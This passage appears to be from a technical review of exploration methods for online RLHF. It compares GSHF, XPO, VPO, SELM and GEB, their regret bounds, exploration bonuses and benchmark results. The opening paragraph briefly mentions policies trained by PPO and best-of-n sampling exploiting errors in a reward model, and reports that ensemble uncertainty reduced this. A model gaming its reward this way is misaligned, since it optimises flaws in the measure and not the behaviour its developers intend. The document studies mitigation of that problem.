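One heuristic estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models trained on the same data. Coste and colleagues (2023) trained five models independently and used their mean score minus a multiple of their variance as the reward. Xiong and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the tendency of PPO and best-of-n sampling to exploit errors in the reward.

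That formula steers a policy away from uncertain responses, whereas exploration requires seeking them out. It also measures the variance of single scores, but the learner should choose pairs by the variance of the difference between two scores, because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. If one model scores two answers 5 and 4 and another scores them 1 and 0, each answer's score varies widely, yet the difference is 1 in both models, and a label provides information only about that difference. The variance of the difference can still be misleadingly low, since models that start from the same pretrained network may share an error.

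A single epistemic neural network produces a similar spread of reward estimates. It takes a random index as an extra input, and each value of the index gives a different plausible reward function. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) drew two indices for each prompt and compared the responses that scored highest under each. They reported reaching a given quality with far fewer comparisons than passive sampling needed. Xie and colleagues call these results positive but point out that the experiment trained only a reward model, which accepted or rejected responses from a fixed reference policy. They add that Ye and colleagues (2024), who tried exploration schemes inspired by the theory, reported results only on reward-modelling benchmarks. These experiments support choosing pairs by uncertainty to improve a reward model, but they don't test the full loop, in which the policy changes after each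 batch and its new responses may fall where the uncertainty estimates are poor.

### Best-of-8 in place of the enhancer

Xiong and colleagues don't estimate uncertainty in their GSHF experiments. They keep only the general idea behind the enhancer, which is to differ from the main agent as much as possible while keeping the KL divergence moderate. They list several ways to do this. The developers of Claude compared responses from checkpoints saved at different points in training, and the developers of Llama 2 did the same while also varying the sampling temperature. In their larger experiment, Xiong and colleagues use best-of-n sampling with n = 8, which draws eight responses from the main agent and keeps the one with the highest reward.

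The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 8 this is log 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2 nats, so at β = 0.1 the KL penalty lowers the objective by at most 0.12. The bound grows slowly, reaching only 3.2 nats at n = 64. Best-of-8 therefore keeps the divergence moderate, as intended, but it selects responses with high estimated reward, which are not necessarily uncertain ones.

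The two criteria can give very different results in the three-response example. If the fitted reward ranks A first and C last, eight draws contain at least one A with probability 99.6%, so best-of-8 almost always returns A. It returns C only if all eight draws are C, which happens about four times in 100 billion. Γ is then 0.028, compared with 0.19 for the enhancer. The KL term is 0.067, which is more than Γ, so this policy is outside the constraint set. If the fitted reward ranks C first instead, best-of-8 returns C 34% of the time. It then explores well, but only because the reward model already ranks the unfamiliar response highest.

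Best-of-8 could improve training even if the learner knew the reward exactly and had nothing to explore. Its output is usually better than an ordinary sample, so DPO learns from a good response that the policy would otherwise rarely give.

### GSHF's experiments

In the smaller experiment, which also tested multi-step RSO on a 3-billion-parameter model, Hybrid GSHF began with DPO on existing comparisons and collected new ones over two more rounds. In those rounds it compared responses from its current model with responses from the initial model. This simpler variant of the algorithm skips the search for an enhancer, so the experiment does not test the enhancer or any substitute for it.

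| | Offline DPO | Hybrid GSHF |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on existing / fresh responses | 77,000 / 0 | 25,000 / 52,000 |
| Gold reward, familiar prompts | 2.15 | 2.67 |
| Gold reward, other prompts | 1.71 | 2.46 |
| Mean response length | 241 | 263 |

The DPO baseline was strong, because Xiong and colleagues used the gold reward to pick its best checkpoint. GPT-4 preferred hybrid GSHF on 42 of 100 familiar prompts and DPO on 13, a difference that is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence on other prompts is less clear. The reported 25 wins, 21 losses and 54 ties give a score of 0.52 if a tie counts as half a win, but the summary table gives 0.59. The counts are also identical to those for RSO, so one of the entries is probably a copying error. Response length grew from 161 to 243 to 263 over the three rounds, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the gain in reward.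 But the final length is only 9% above DPO's, so length is unlikely to explain most of the difference between the two methods. The experiment is good evidence for collecting labels on fresh responses.

The larger experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations. It ran three rounds of DPO with about 20,000 comparisons each and used best-of-8 for exploration. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own, the final model won 30.49% of the time, or 24.17% after correcting for GPT-4's bias toward long answers. A later model reached a corrected rate of 34.79%, but its training also used a stronger reward model, filtered prompts and additional prompts written by ChatGPT.

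The corrected rate was well above those of two baselines. One was an existing model trained by offline DPO, which differed in its data and number of rounds. The other was RAFT, which repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n responses. RAFT also uses best-of-n, so its lower score suggests that the contrast with a rejected response matters. Xiong and colleagues report no run that pairs two ordinary samples under otherwise equal conditions, and none that chooses pairs by uncertainty, so their results cannot separate the effect of exploration from that of better training pairs.

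A comparison in the XPO paper comes closer to the missing ablation. Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO with two samples per prompt. They used the same base model, prompts and preference model as Dong and colleagues (2024), who had drawn eight samples per prompt and paired the best with the worst.

| Pairs for iterative DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard (chat) | GSM8K (maths) |
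|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| Best and worst of eight | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

Best-and-worst-of-eight scored higher on one chat benchmark and lower on the other. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates on both can vary by 3 to 4 points between random seeds, so neither difference means much. On maths, using eight samples scored almost 6 points higher, but the gain could come from exploration, better pairs or generating four times as many responses.

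### Two-stage sampling when the reference policy has good coverage

The search for uncertain responses is unnecessary if the reference policy already produces enough variety. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a guarantee for a two-stage scheme that omits this search. The learner collects data from the reference policy, fits a reward, and computes the Gibbs policy for that reward. It then collects the remaining data from the Gibbs policy and fits the reward again. The scheme still needs the planning oracle, but it uses no enhancer or bonus.

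For rewards in a constant range, the number of comparisons is of order

max(D² / β², 1 / (βε)) · log N,

where N is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class. The coefficient D² describes the coverage of the reference policy. It is the largest possible ratio between two reward models' squared disagreement on a single response and their average squared disagreement on the reference policy's responses. With β = 0.1, D² = 10 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 1,000 and the second 10,000, before constants and the logarithm. A rate of 1/ε² would give a million. In earlier bounds the coverage coefficient typically multiplied the whole expression, whereas here poor coverage only sets a minimum amount of data. Zhao and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for small ε, so the dependence on ε cannot be improved.

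The minimum can still be very large. If two reward models differ only on one response, which the reference policy gives with probability q, then D² is at least 1/q. For a response that appears once in a million samples, D²/β² is at least 100 million at β = 0.1. The theorem therefore replaces the enhancer's search with an assumption about the reference policy that developers cannot easily check for a language model.

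### The second response in XPO

XPO takes its second response from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues say that if both responses come from the current policy, the algorithm can fail to explore when β is small, even if the reference policy has good coverage.

In each round, the proof uses the fixed second policy to bound the learner's error on new pairs of responses by its error on past pairs. Coverability limits how often the first response can be unfamiliar. The second response always comes from the same distribution, so its probability cancels from the calculation. If both policies change, a pair can be new even when each response alone is familiar, and the cancellation fails. Any fixed policy can replace the reference policy, and Xie and colleagues say that some changing ones also work, such as a uniform mixture of all policies so far.

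Their experiment did not follow this rule. The main text describes pairs drawn from the current policy. In the appendix on implementation, Xie and colleagues say they mainly followed a general version of XPO, which leaves the second sampling policy open, and set this policy equal to the current one. This made no difference in the first round, because the current policy was still the reference policy, but the second and third rounds used the sampling scheme that the paper warns against.

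The theorem for the general version formally allows this choice, but its bound contains a coefficient for how much the error on new pairs can exceed the error on past ones. Xie and colleagues bound this coefficient only for a fixed second policy. For the sampling in the experiment, it could be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing useful. The appendix doesn't explain the change. It may have been made because a trained model usually beats the reference model easily, so many labels from comparing the two would be predictable.

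### Lower bounds for earlier sampling rules

Li and Yan (2025) argue in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that both ways of choosing the second response can waste comparisons. They begin with VPO, which Cen and colleagues proposed at about the same time as XPO. VPO draws both responses from the current policy. Comparisons leave a constant in the reward undetermined, so VPO measures rewards relative to the average reward of a fixed calibration policy. It is optimistic, favouring responses whose advantage over that policy is uncertain.

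Their first example has three responses and no prompt. The best response has reward 1 and the other two have reward 0, and the calibration policy always gives the best one. In the first round, both samples miss the best response with probability 4/9. When this happens, its advantage over the other two remains uncertain, so optimism raises the probability of those two, and the learner compares them with each other. These comparisons give no information about the best response, whose probability falls to at most exp(−r_max/β), where r_max is the largest reward allowed. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, which is about 11,000 rounds at r_max = 1 and β = 0.1.

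XPO avoids this problem by taking the second response from the reference policy, so that the comparisons test the differences its optimism depends on. Li and Yan's second example targets this rule. The reference policy almost always gives a response with reward 0, while the two good responses have rewards r_max and r_max − 2. At r_max = 10, the bad response beats either of them less than once in 2,000 comparisons, so the labels do little to distinguish the two good responses. The learner can then remain suboptimal for up to exp(r_max)/2 rounds, again about 11,000.

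This second lower bound is much weaker. It guarantees a shortfall of only 0.01, with probability 1/64, and it needs a wide reward range. At r_max = 2, the smallest value the example permits, the bound covers only the first few rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, as in GSHF's theory, the example cannot arise. Neither lower bound applies directly to XPO's experiment, because that experiment drew both responses from the current policy. It also computed its bonus on the responses in the training data, without a fixed calibration policy.

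Li and Yan let the comparison policy improve along with the learner. In each round, one response comes from the current policy and the other from the previous round's policy, and optimism is measured relative to the current policy. Both responses are then reasonably good, and comparing them tests the differences that led to the latest update. Under an assumption relating the reference policy to human preferences, regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is T^0.52 at β = 0.1, and the bound is polynomial in all the other parameters. Xie and colleagues had described exponential dependence on the reward range as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but Li and Yan's bound avoids it, at least when the set of responses is small.

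The result is still far from covering language models. It applies to a bandit with A possible responses and no prompts, and for β = 0 the regret bound is of order (A^(3/2) r_max^(3/2) + A² r_max) · √T, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 possible responses and r_max = 1, the bound improves on the trivial limit of 1 per round only after about a trillion rounds. In every round, the learner must also find the reward function that maximises the likelihood of all labels plus an optimism term, and the proof assumes that this optimisation is exact.

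## Exploration bonuses added to the training loss

GSHF explores through a separate policy, which the learner must search for in every round. XPO, VPO and SELM instead change the loss that trains the main policy, so that ordinary samples from it include unfamiliar responses. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) introduced VPO, and *Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM. Both papers and the XPO paper came out in May 2024, and the three algorithms add nearly the same term to the DPO loss.

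### From optimism to one extra term

The optimal value of a reward model is the highest objective that any policy could reach if the model were correct. An optimistic learner looks for a reward model that fits the labels well and also has a high optimal value:

minimise over r: L(r) − α · max_π J_r(π).

Here L(r) is the negative log-likelihood of the labels, and J_r is the objective J with r as the reward. Written this way, the problem has a second optimisation inside the first. The KL penalty makes it possible to remove the inner optimisation.

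The planning section showed that the inner maximum equals β · E[log Z(x)], which the learner cannot compute directly. But if π is the Gibbs policy of r, rearranging the Gibbs formula gives

β log Z(x) = r(x, a) − β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x))

for every response a. In the toy case, response A gives 0.6 − 0.151 and response B gives 0.4 + 0.049. Both equal 0.449, the optimal value in the introduction's table. The learner can therefore average the right-hand side over any distribution of responses it likes. If it samples them from some fixed policy ν, then

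optimal value = E_ν[r(x, a)] − β · E_ν[log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x))].

If the first term is the same for all the candidates, a higher optimal value means a lower average of log π(a | x) on the responses from ν. Optimism therefore amounts to making those responses less likely, as far as the labels allow.

XPO uses the reference policy as ν. Its learner already draws one reference response ãᵢ per round for the comparison, and reuses it for the bonus:

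minimise over π: DPO loss on all pairs so far + α · Σ log π(ãᵢ | xᵢ).

Xie and colleagues justify this through a decomposition of the shortfall of any policy π. Let e(x, a) = β log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − r(x, a) be the error of the policy's implied reward, with r the true reward. Then

J(π⋆) − J(π) = β · E_π₀[log π − log π⋆] + E_π[e] − E_π₀[e].

The first term is positive when π gives reference responses more probability than the best policy does, and the bonus reduces it. The other two terms compare the reward error on the policy's own responses with the error on reference responses. Any constant in the reward cancels from this difference, so comparisons between the two kinds of response can reduce the difference. For the reference policy in the toy case, the errors cancel, so the first term, 0.029, is the whole shortfall.

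The three algorithms differ mainly in how they deal with that constant, and in what their authors prove.

| | XPO | VPO | SELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of the constant | The true reward has a fixed mean under π₀ | The mean reward under a fixed calibration policy must be 0 | Subtracts the mean reward of π₀ |
| Term added to the DPO loss | α · sum of log π over reference responses | αβ · average of log(π / π₀) over calibration responses | αβ · average of log π over reference responses |
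| Guarantee | General policy classes | Linear rewards | General policy classes |

VPO has the same bonus as XPO, up to the scale of α, when its calibration policy is the reference policy. Mei and colleagues say that XPO and SELM can both be read as VPO with particular calibration policies.

The guarantees differ greatly in strength. VPO's regret bound is of order exp(2B + B/β) · √(κdT), up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the size of the reward parameters, d is the number of features, and κ is the largest ratio of the calibration policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. At B = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential is about 163,000. With ten features and κ = 1, the bound then improves on the trivial one only after tens of billions of rounds. XPO's bound has no explicit exponential in 1/β. SELM's theorem covers an algorithm closer to XPO than to the one Zhang and colleagues ran. Its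 proof uses Xie and colleagues' technique, which Zhang and colleagues say is not their contribution.

### The weight in XPO's theorem and the weight in its experiment

Theorem 3.1 of Xie and colleagues specifies the bonus weight:

α = c · β / ((V + R) · e^(2R)) · √(log(|Π|T/δ) / (T · C)).

R is the range of the rewards, V/β bounds how far any policy's log-probabilities can be from the reference policy's, C is the coverability coefficient, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and c is a constant whose value the theorem does not give. With this weight, the best policy of the run falls short of the optimum by at most the order of

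(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

This assumes the learner finds the exact minimum in every round. Although Xie and colleagues note that V can be measured and controlled in practice, C cannot, because it depends on the responses of every policy the network could represent. With c = V = R = 1, β = 0.1, T = 10,000 and a logarithmic term equal to 100, the formula gives an α of about 0.0007 for C = 1, 0.00007 for C = 100 and 0.000007 for C = 10,000.

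A wrong guess gradually weakens the guarantee. The proof adds two terms, one proportional to the weight α and the other to 1/α, and the theorem's value of α balances them. A weight ten times too large or too small makes their sum about five times larger, so the learner would need about 25 times as many comparisons for the same bound.

In the experiment, α was 0.00001 in the first round, 0.000005 in the second and 0 in the third, with β = 0.1 throughout. The appendix lists these values without explaining them. A declining schedule is sensible, since the last model collects no further data and exploration would serve no purpose, but the theorem covers only a fixed α. Because α was 0 in the third round, an ordinary DPO update produced the final model. The bonus could influence that model only through the earlier rounds, mainly by changing the responses that annotators compared.

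These weights are small. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes down the log-probability of a rejected response with a gradient of magnitude β/2 = 0.05. The bonus adds a gradient of magnitude 0.00001 in the first round, which is 5,000 times smaller. The bonus could still have had an effect, because the DPO loss on a pair doesn't change when the probabilities of both responses fall by the same factor, so it doesn't counteract a weak push in that direction. But the small weights make it less clear that the bonus caused any difference in the results.

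Zhang and colleagues found that SELM with a weight α of 0.0001 had nearly the same win rates as iterative DPO, while large values made the model overly optimistic and less effective. Their derivation multiplies α by β but their pseudocode does not, so it is uncertain how to convert α to XPO's scale. On the pseudocode's scale, 0.0001 is ten times XPO's largest weight.

XPO's implementation also clips log(π / π₀) to the range −500 to 500 inside the bonus. Without a limit, a policy could lower the loss indefinitely by making a reference response less and less likely. Xie and colleagues say the theorem's bound on probability ratios motivated the clipping. At β = 0.1, a limit of 500 corresponds to V = 50, which is very loose for rewards between 0 and 1.

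### Why training may miss the minimum

For a policy that is log-linear in known features, the DPO loss is convex, so gradient descent with suitable steps approaches its global minimum. Xie and colleagues point out that adding the bonus breaks this convexity. The log-probability of a response is a linear function of the parameters minus the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so it is concave, and adding a concave term to a convex loss can create several minima. They expect the problem to become harder as β approaches zero and say that the objective becomes convex once β is large compared with the reward range. They leave a detailed analysis to future work.

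The toy case shows what can go wrong. Suppose annotators have compared A with B 20 times and chosen A only 9 times, which happens about a quarter of the time even though A is better. The 20 reference responses in the bonus contain 2 As and 18 Bs. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.03, the objective has two minima.

| | Implied reward difference, A − B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without the bonus | −0.20 | 1.5% |
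| Local minimum with the bonus | −0.32 | 0.5% |
| Global minimum with the bonus | 0.94 | 99.9% |

The global minimum is the optimistic one, because the labels so far barely constrain the reward difference and a large advantage for A would mean a lot to gain. Gradient descent in small steps from the reference policy doesn't reach it. The labels initially push the policy towards B, and the bonus, which favours any move away from the reference policy, then pushes it further that way. The policy ends up giving A less often than it would under plain DPO.

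Which minimum training reaches affects the next round of data, which pairs the new policy's responses with the reference policy's. About 90% of those pairs would contain both A and B, and so test the uncertain difference, at the global minimum, compared with only about 10% at the local minimum. Both policies are worse than the reference policy on the true objective (0.370 at the global minimum and 0.392 at the local one, against 0.420), so the global minimum's only benefit is the comparisons it generates.

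In this example the objective stays convex until the weight α exceeds roughly β² = 0.01, and the weights in XPO's experiments are far below that. A language model has no such margin, because the labels leave many directions untested. The DPO loss is flat in those directions, so any positive α makes the objective concave there. The network's parametrisation adds further non-convexity, with or without a bonus.

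Xie and colleagues' proof can also be used to estimate roughly how precisely training must find the minimum. The proof uses only the fact that the chosen policy has an objective no higher than that of π⋆. If training stops a distance g above the minimum, measured per comparison, that inequality weakens by g, and the bound on the policy's shortfall grows by (β/α) · g. With β = 0.1 and α = 0.00001, the multiplier is 10,000, so an optimisation error of 0.00001 per comparison could add 0.1 to the bound. The move from 10% to 45% in the introduction lowered the average DPO loss by 0.005, which is 500 times that error. With a larger α, the same error adds less to the bound, but the objective is also less convex.

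One of VPO's experiments measures regret directly. Mei and colleagues used a bandit with ten responses and rewards drawn between 0 and 1, took 20 gradient steps per round instead of solving for the minimum, and averaged over 50 runs. With a suitable α, VPO had slightly more regret than plain maximum likelihood during the first 100 rounds and less in the long run, as one expects from exploration, despite the inexact optimisation. But β was 1, as large as the reward range, so the problem was probably in the easy regime that Xie and colleagues describe, and the result is weak evidence about β = 0.1.

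### Benchmark results for XPO and SELM

Xie and colleagues compared XPO with the iterative DPO run from the previous section, using the same starting model, prompts, preference model and number of rounds.

| | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: DPO / XPO | Arena-Hard: DPO / XPO | GSM8K: DPO / XPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Round 1 | 23.27 / 22.14 | 19.2 / 18.7 | 77.79 / 76.57 |
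| Round 2 | 23.68 / 24.65 | 20.1 / 23.2 | 72.10 / 75.51 |
| Round 3 | 27.33 / 29.35 | 24.9 / 27.2 | 72.93 / 75.97 |

XPO finished 2.0 points ahead on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 ahead on Arena-Hard. Both leads are smaller than the 3 to 4 points by which scores can vary between random seeds, and Xie and colleagues call the evaluation preliminary. XPO was slightly behind after the first round, when the bonus had not yet affected the data, and ahead afterwards. This order fits the theory, but random variation could also produce it.

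Iterative DPO achieves most of the improvement over the starting model without a bonus. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 18 points, while XPO, which adds a bonus, raised it by 20. On the nine academic benchmarks, the final DPO model averages 59.5 and the final XPO model 59.6, but DPO would be slightly ahead if GSM8K were excluded.

Xie and colleagues also conclude that XPO matches methods with heuristic exploration while using much less preference data. They compare it with the best-and-worst-of-eight model from the previous section, so the reduction is in the number of generated responses. XPO scored lower than that model on AlpacaEval 2 and higher on Arena-Hard. Plain iterative DPO with two responses did too, so the bonus may not be responsible for the reduction.

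SELM's gains over iterative DPO are similar in size. Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings for iterative DPO and reused them for SELM, which favors the baseline. After three rounds of training from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, SELM scored 24.25 on AlpacaEval 2 and iterative DPO scored 22.19. Starting from Llama 3, the scores were 34.67 and 33.17. SELM had been slightly behind after two rounds from both starting models. On MT-Bench, where a model grades answers in two-turn conversations out of ten, SELM finished ahead by 0.15 with Zephyr and 0.07 with Llama 3.

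The procedure behind these numbers differs noticeably from the theory. For each prompt, SELM's learner generates one response, and a small ranking model ranks it with two responses from an existing dataset. The learner trains on the best and worst of the three. It also replaces the reference policy with the latest model after every round, so the bonus discourages responses the previous model tended to generate. Two runs whose results have the same sign as XPO's make a small benefit somewhat more plausible, but none of these comparisons is large enough to establish one.

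### The objection that the bonus changes nothing

A later paper disputes the principle behind these bonuses. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that adding the optimal value to the reward-fitting loss leaves the resulting set of policies exactly as it was. Their Lemma 3.1 concerns the two-level problem at the start of this section, with the usual KL penalty. A short proof uses the constant that comparisons cannot determine:

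1. Add any number c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x. Reward differences stay the same, and so do the fit to the labels and the Gibbs policy.
2. The objective of every policy rises by E[c(x)], and the optimal value rises with it.
3. The learner can therefore make the bonus as large as it likes without changing the policy, so the bonus gives it no reason to prefer one policy to another.

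As written, the problem has no solution because c(x) can grow without limit. Li and colleagues avoid this by writing every reward as β log(π / π₀). This makes Z(x) equal to 1 for every policy, so the bonus is log 1 = 0 and only the DPO loss remains.

The argument is correct for a reward model that is free to shift, but VPO's reward model is not. Mei and colleagues identify the same ambiguity themselves and introduce Assumption 1 to remove it: the average reward over prompts and over responses from the calibration policy must be zero. A shift that satisfies this condition has an average of zero over prompts, so it leaves the optimal value unchanged and step 2 of the proof no longer helps. The bonus that remains is

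−β · E_cal[log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x))],

where the responses come from the calibration policy. This varies with π. The assumption costs nothing for any fixed calibration policy, because subtracting a constant from the true reward makes it hold without changing a single preference.

If the calibration policy is π₀, the expression equals β · KL(π₀ ‖ π), which by the identity in the planning section is how far the reference policy falls short of the optimum under the candidate reward model. The calibrated bonus therefore favours reward models under which training can improve most on the reference policy. In the toy case it is 0.029 under the true rewards and would be 0 if A and B had equal rewards.

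SELM avoids the lemma in the same way. Zhang and colleagues replace the reward in the bonus with the reward minus its average under the reference policy, so a shift in the reward cancels out. XPO does not maximise over a free reward model. Its decomposition contains only the true reward and log-probabilities, and the learner cannot shift either.

Li and colleagues accept much of this in an appendix. They say that adaptations and approximations keep the losses used in practice effective, but object that these don't carry over to penalties other than the KL divergence. This objection is much narrower than the lemma suggests. They add that VPO's implementation computes the average on rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero. Shifting the reward could always correct the average, so the more serious problem is that the rejected responses change with the policy, whereas Assumption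 1 requires a fixed distribution independent of the algorithm.

For two other penalties, based on the Hellinger distance and the forward KL divergence, Li and colleagues prove that the uncalibrated bonus is highest when the policy equals the reference policy, so it discourages exploration. They trained models with this bonus, which they call FEB (failed exploratory bonus). Under the usual KL penalty, FEB's scores were identical to DPO's, as expected if the two losses are the same. Under the other two penalties, FEB had a lower win rate than the corresponding version of DPO in three of four comparisons.

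A bonus that the lemma does not eliminate can still explore poorly, since Li and Yan's lower bound for VPO holds even under the calibration condition.

### Optimism about value and optimism about rare responses

The dispute also involves two definitions of optimism. In the regret proofs for XPO and VPO, a learner is optimistic if it favours models with a high optimal value. Under Li and colleagues' definition, the less often the learner has sampled a response, the more strongly the bonus must favour raising that response's probability. They cannot compute the sampling frequency, so they use the reference policy's probability instead.

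XPO's bonus satisfies both definitions. Minimising Σ π₀(a | x) log π(a | x) pushes down each response's probability in proportion to π₀(a | x) / π(a | x), so for a given π(a | x) the push is weakest on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Li and colleagues therefore treat the implemented losses of XPO and SELM as special cases of their framework.

In general, though, neither definition implies the other. VPO with a calibration policy unrelated to π₀ is optimistic about value, but the strength of its bonus depends on the calibration policy's probabilities and not on π₀. It therefore satisfies Li and colleagues' condition only as an equality, and they require a strict inequality. Conversely, one of their own bonuses, which penalises the average of π(a | x) over reference responses, satisfies their condition but doesn't correspond to the optimal value of any reward model in the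 derivation above.

The difference affects what each paper has proved. Favouring a high optimal value leads to a regret bound through the classical argument for optimism described in the introduction. Li and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 shows that their bonuses satisfy the condition on rare responses, but it doesn't bound regret or the number of comparisons. Some responses are also rare because they are nonsense, and a bonus for rarity relies on the DPO loss to rule them out.

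### GEB against the earlier bonuses

Li and colleagues propose a framework called GEB (general exploratory bonus). It starts from the same two-level problem but lets the reward in the bonus depend on the reference policy's probabilities, which offsets the pull towards that policy. They test three versions. Under the KL penalty, each version changes an average over responses from the reference policy. The first lowers the average of π(a | x), the second raises the average of 1/π(a | x), and the third raises the average of arctanh(1 − π(a | x)).

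These formulas are hard to use on long texts. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of about 0.37, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, so the first bonus would be too small to matter and the second too large to compute. A working implementation presumably rescales the probabilities, for example by averaging over tokens.

Li and colleagues ran each method for three rounds on two models, using a reward model as the annotator. The table gives each final model's win rate against its starting model on held-out prompts, followed by its average reward. All results are under the KL penalty.

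| Method | Mistral 7B: win rate / reward | Llama 3 8B: win rate / reward |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.42 / 0.7480 | 73.11 / 0.8050 |
| SELM | 77.56 / 0.7530 | 74.19 / 0.8126 |
| XPO | 79.71 / 0.7492 | 72.40 / 0.8119 |
| VPO | 78.57 / 0.7426 | 71.61 / 0.7971 |
| GEB, average of π | 81.00 / 0.7542 | 74.34 / 0.8156 |
| GEB, average of 1/π | 80.00 / 0.7554 | 74.76 / 0.8102 |
| GEB, arctanh | 79.71 / 0.7559 | 74.98 / 0.8080 |

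None of the three earlier bonuses clearly beat DPO. XPO's win rate was 1.3 points higher than DPO's on one model and 0.7 points lower on the other. SELM was worse than DPO where XPO was better, and better where XPO was worse. VPO matched DPO on Mistral and was 1.5 points lower on Llama. All the GEB versions beat DPO on both models. They also matched or beat every earlier bonus, with one version tying XPO on Mistral.

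Li and colleagues repeated the DPO and GEB runs five times each. On Mistral, DPO averaged 77.5 and the GEB versions averaged between 79.6 and 80.6. On Llama, DPO averaged 72.9 and the GEB versions between 73.9 and 74.6. The standard deviations were about 1 point, and five of the six differences between DPO and GEB under the KL penalty had p-values below 0.05. This is better evidence than the XPO and SELM papers give for their own bonuses, but the repeats did not include XPO, VPO or SELM. With a standard deviation of about 1 point, a 1.3-point difference between single runs is not enough to rank GEB above XPO.

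The way the bonus weight was chosen for the main runs also favors the bonus over plain DPO. Li and colleagues report the best performance among weights of 1, 10⁻², 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸. Even if the bonus had no effect, the best of five runs would exceed the average run by about 1.2 standard deviations, and plain DPO has no corresponding setting to adjust. The repeated runs avoid this advantage only if the weights were fixed beforehand.

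It is also uncertain how much of GEB's gain comes from exploration. The policy did sample more responses that the reference policy considers unlikely, but the share of distinct four-word sequences in its output barely changed. It was 0.842 with DPO and between 0.842 and 0.845 with GEB. Li and colleagues compute the bonus only on rejected responses, which raised GEB's win rates compared with using all responses. They argue that rejected responses lie in underexplored regions, so the restricted bonus still works in the intended direction. This is hard to accept, because the bonus lowers the probability of whatever responses it is computed on. Applied to rejected responses, it mostly strengthens the penalty DPO already places on them, which might help even without exploration.

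Li and colleagues also tested exploration more directly. They took about 17,000 maths problems and removed those that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could solve within two attempts. Ordinary samples rarely contain correct answers to the remaining 12,000, so a bonus should be most useful there. The researchers trained with DPO and with each version of GEB, replacing the preference model with a program that checks answers, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

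| Benchmark | DPO | GEB versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8 | 92.8–93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8 | 64.6–65.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2 | 28.2–29.5 |

These gains are several times larger than those on chat prompts, and they appear where the theory predicts them. However, they come from a single setting that did not include XPO, VPO or SELM, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. The same result was more extreme in an artificial bandit with 1,000 responses, where the reference policy almost never gives the best response. After 5,000 rounds, DPO had settled on an inferior response, while all three GEB versions had found the best one.

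## Assumptions about labels, reward range and model class

Even if a learner minimises every loss exactly, the guarantees hold only if labels follow a particular random process, rewards lie in a limited range, and the model class contains the right answer without being too rich.

### Random labels

The proofs assume that each label is a random draw from a Bradley–Terry model with one fixed reward function. This lets the learner infer accurate win probabilities from a good fit to the labels. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives one version of this result. Suppose the class contains N reward models. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class that fits the labels at least as well as the true reward has a total squared error in its win probabilities of at most 4 log(N/δ). If log(N/δ) is 100, the average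 squared error after 40,000 comparisons is at most 400/40,000 = 0.01, so a typical error in a win probability is at most about 0.1.

In the experiments, a neural network labels the preferences. Xiong and colleagues use UltraRM-13B, a reward model that scores each response separately. The learner could draw a random label from the sigmoid of the score difference or mark the higher-scoring response as preferred. Xiong and colleagues describe the second procedure for their rejection-sampling pairs, but for the online comparisons they say only that the gold reward provided the label. Xie and colleagues write in their main text that a pairwise preference model generated the feedback, and they don't mention random draws there. They built on the pipeline of Dong and colleagues, which ranks eight responses and pairs the best with the worst, without drawing labels at random. The higher-scoring response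 was therefore probably always labelled as preferred in these experiments, though neither paper's description is detailed enough to confirm this.

If so, no finite Bradley–Terry reward fits the labels. In the toy case, A would win every comparison with B. The DPO loss on such a pair is 0.598 at the true reward difference of 0.2, where the policy gives A 45% of the time. The loss falls to 0.313 at a difference of 1, where the policy gives A 99.96% of the time, and keeps falling as the difference grows. The learning rate and the number of steps, or any limit the model class places on rewards, then determine where training ends, instead of β. A network that cannot rank every training pair correctly may still settle at finite rewards, but those rewards reflect how hard the ranking is to learn, and only indirectly how strong the preferences are.

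Deterministic labels make it easier to find the better response. One is enough to establish that A is better than B, whereas random labels require about 270 comparisons to do so with 95% confidence. Experiments that use deterministic labels may therefore need much less data than experiments with human annotators. But a reward gap of 0.2 produces the same label as a gap of 5, so the labels don't reveal the size of the gap, which the Gibbs policy depends on.

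Xiong and colleagues observed that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss typically did not have the highest gold reward, which could appear after two or three passes over the data. If the labels were random and the model class contained the optimal policy, the lowest expected loss would identify that policy. The mismatch is only weak evidence that these assumptions fail, because the gold reward leaves out the KL penalty and so favours policies that have moved further from the reference policy.

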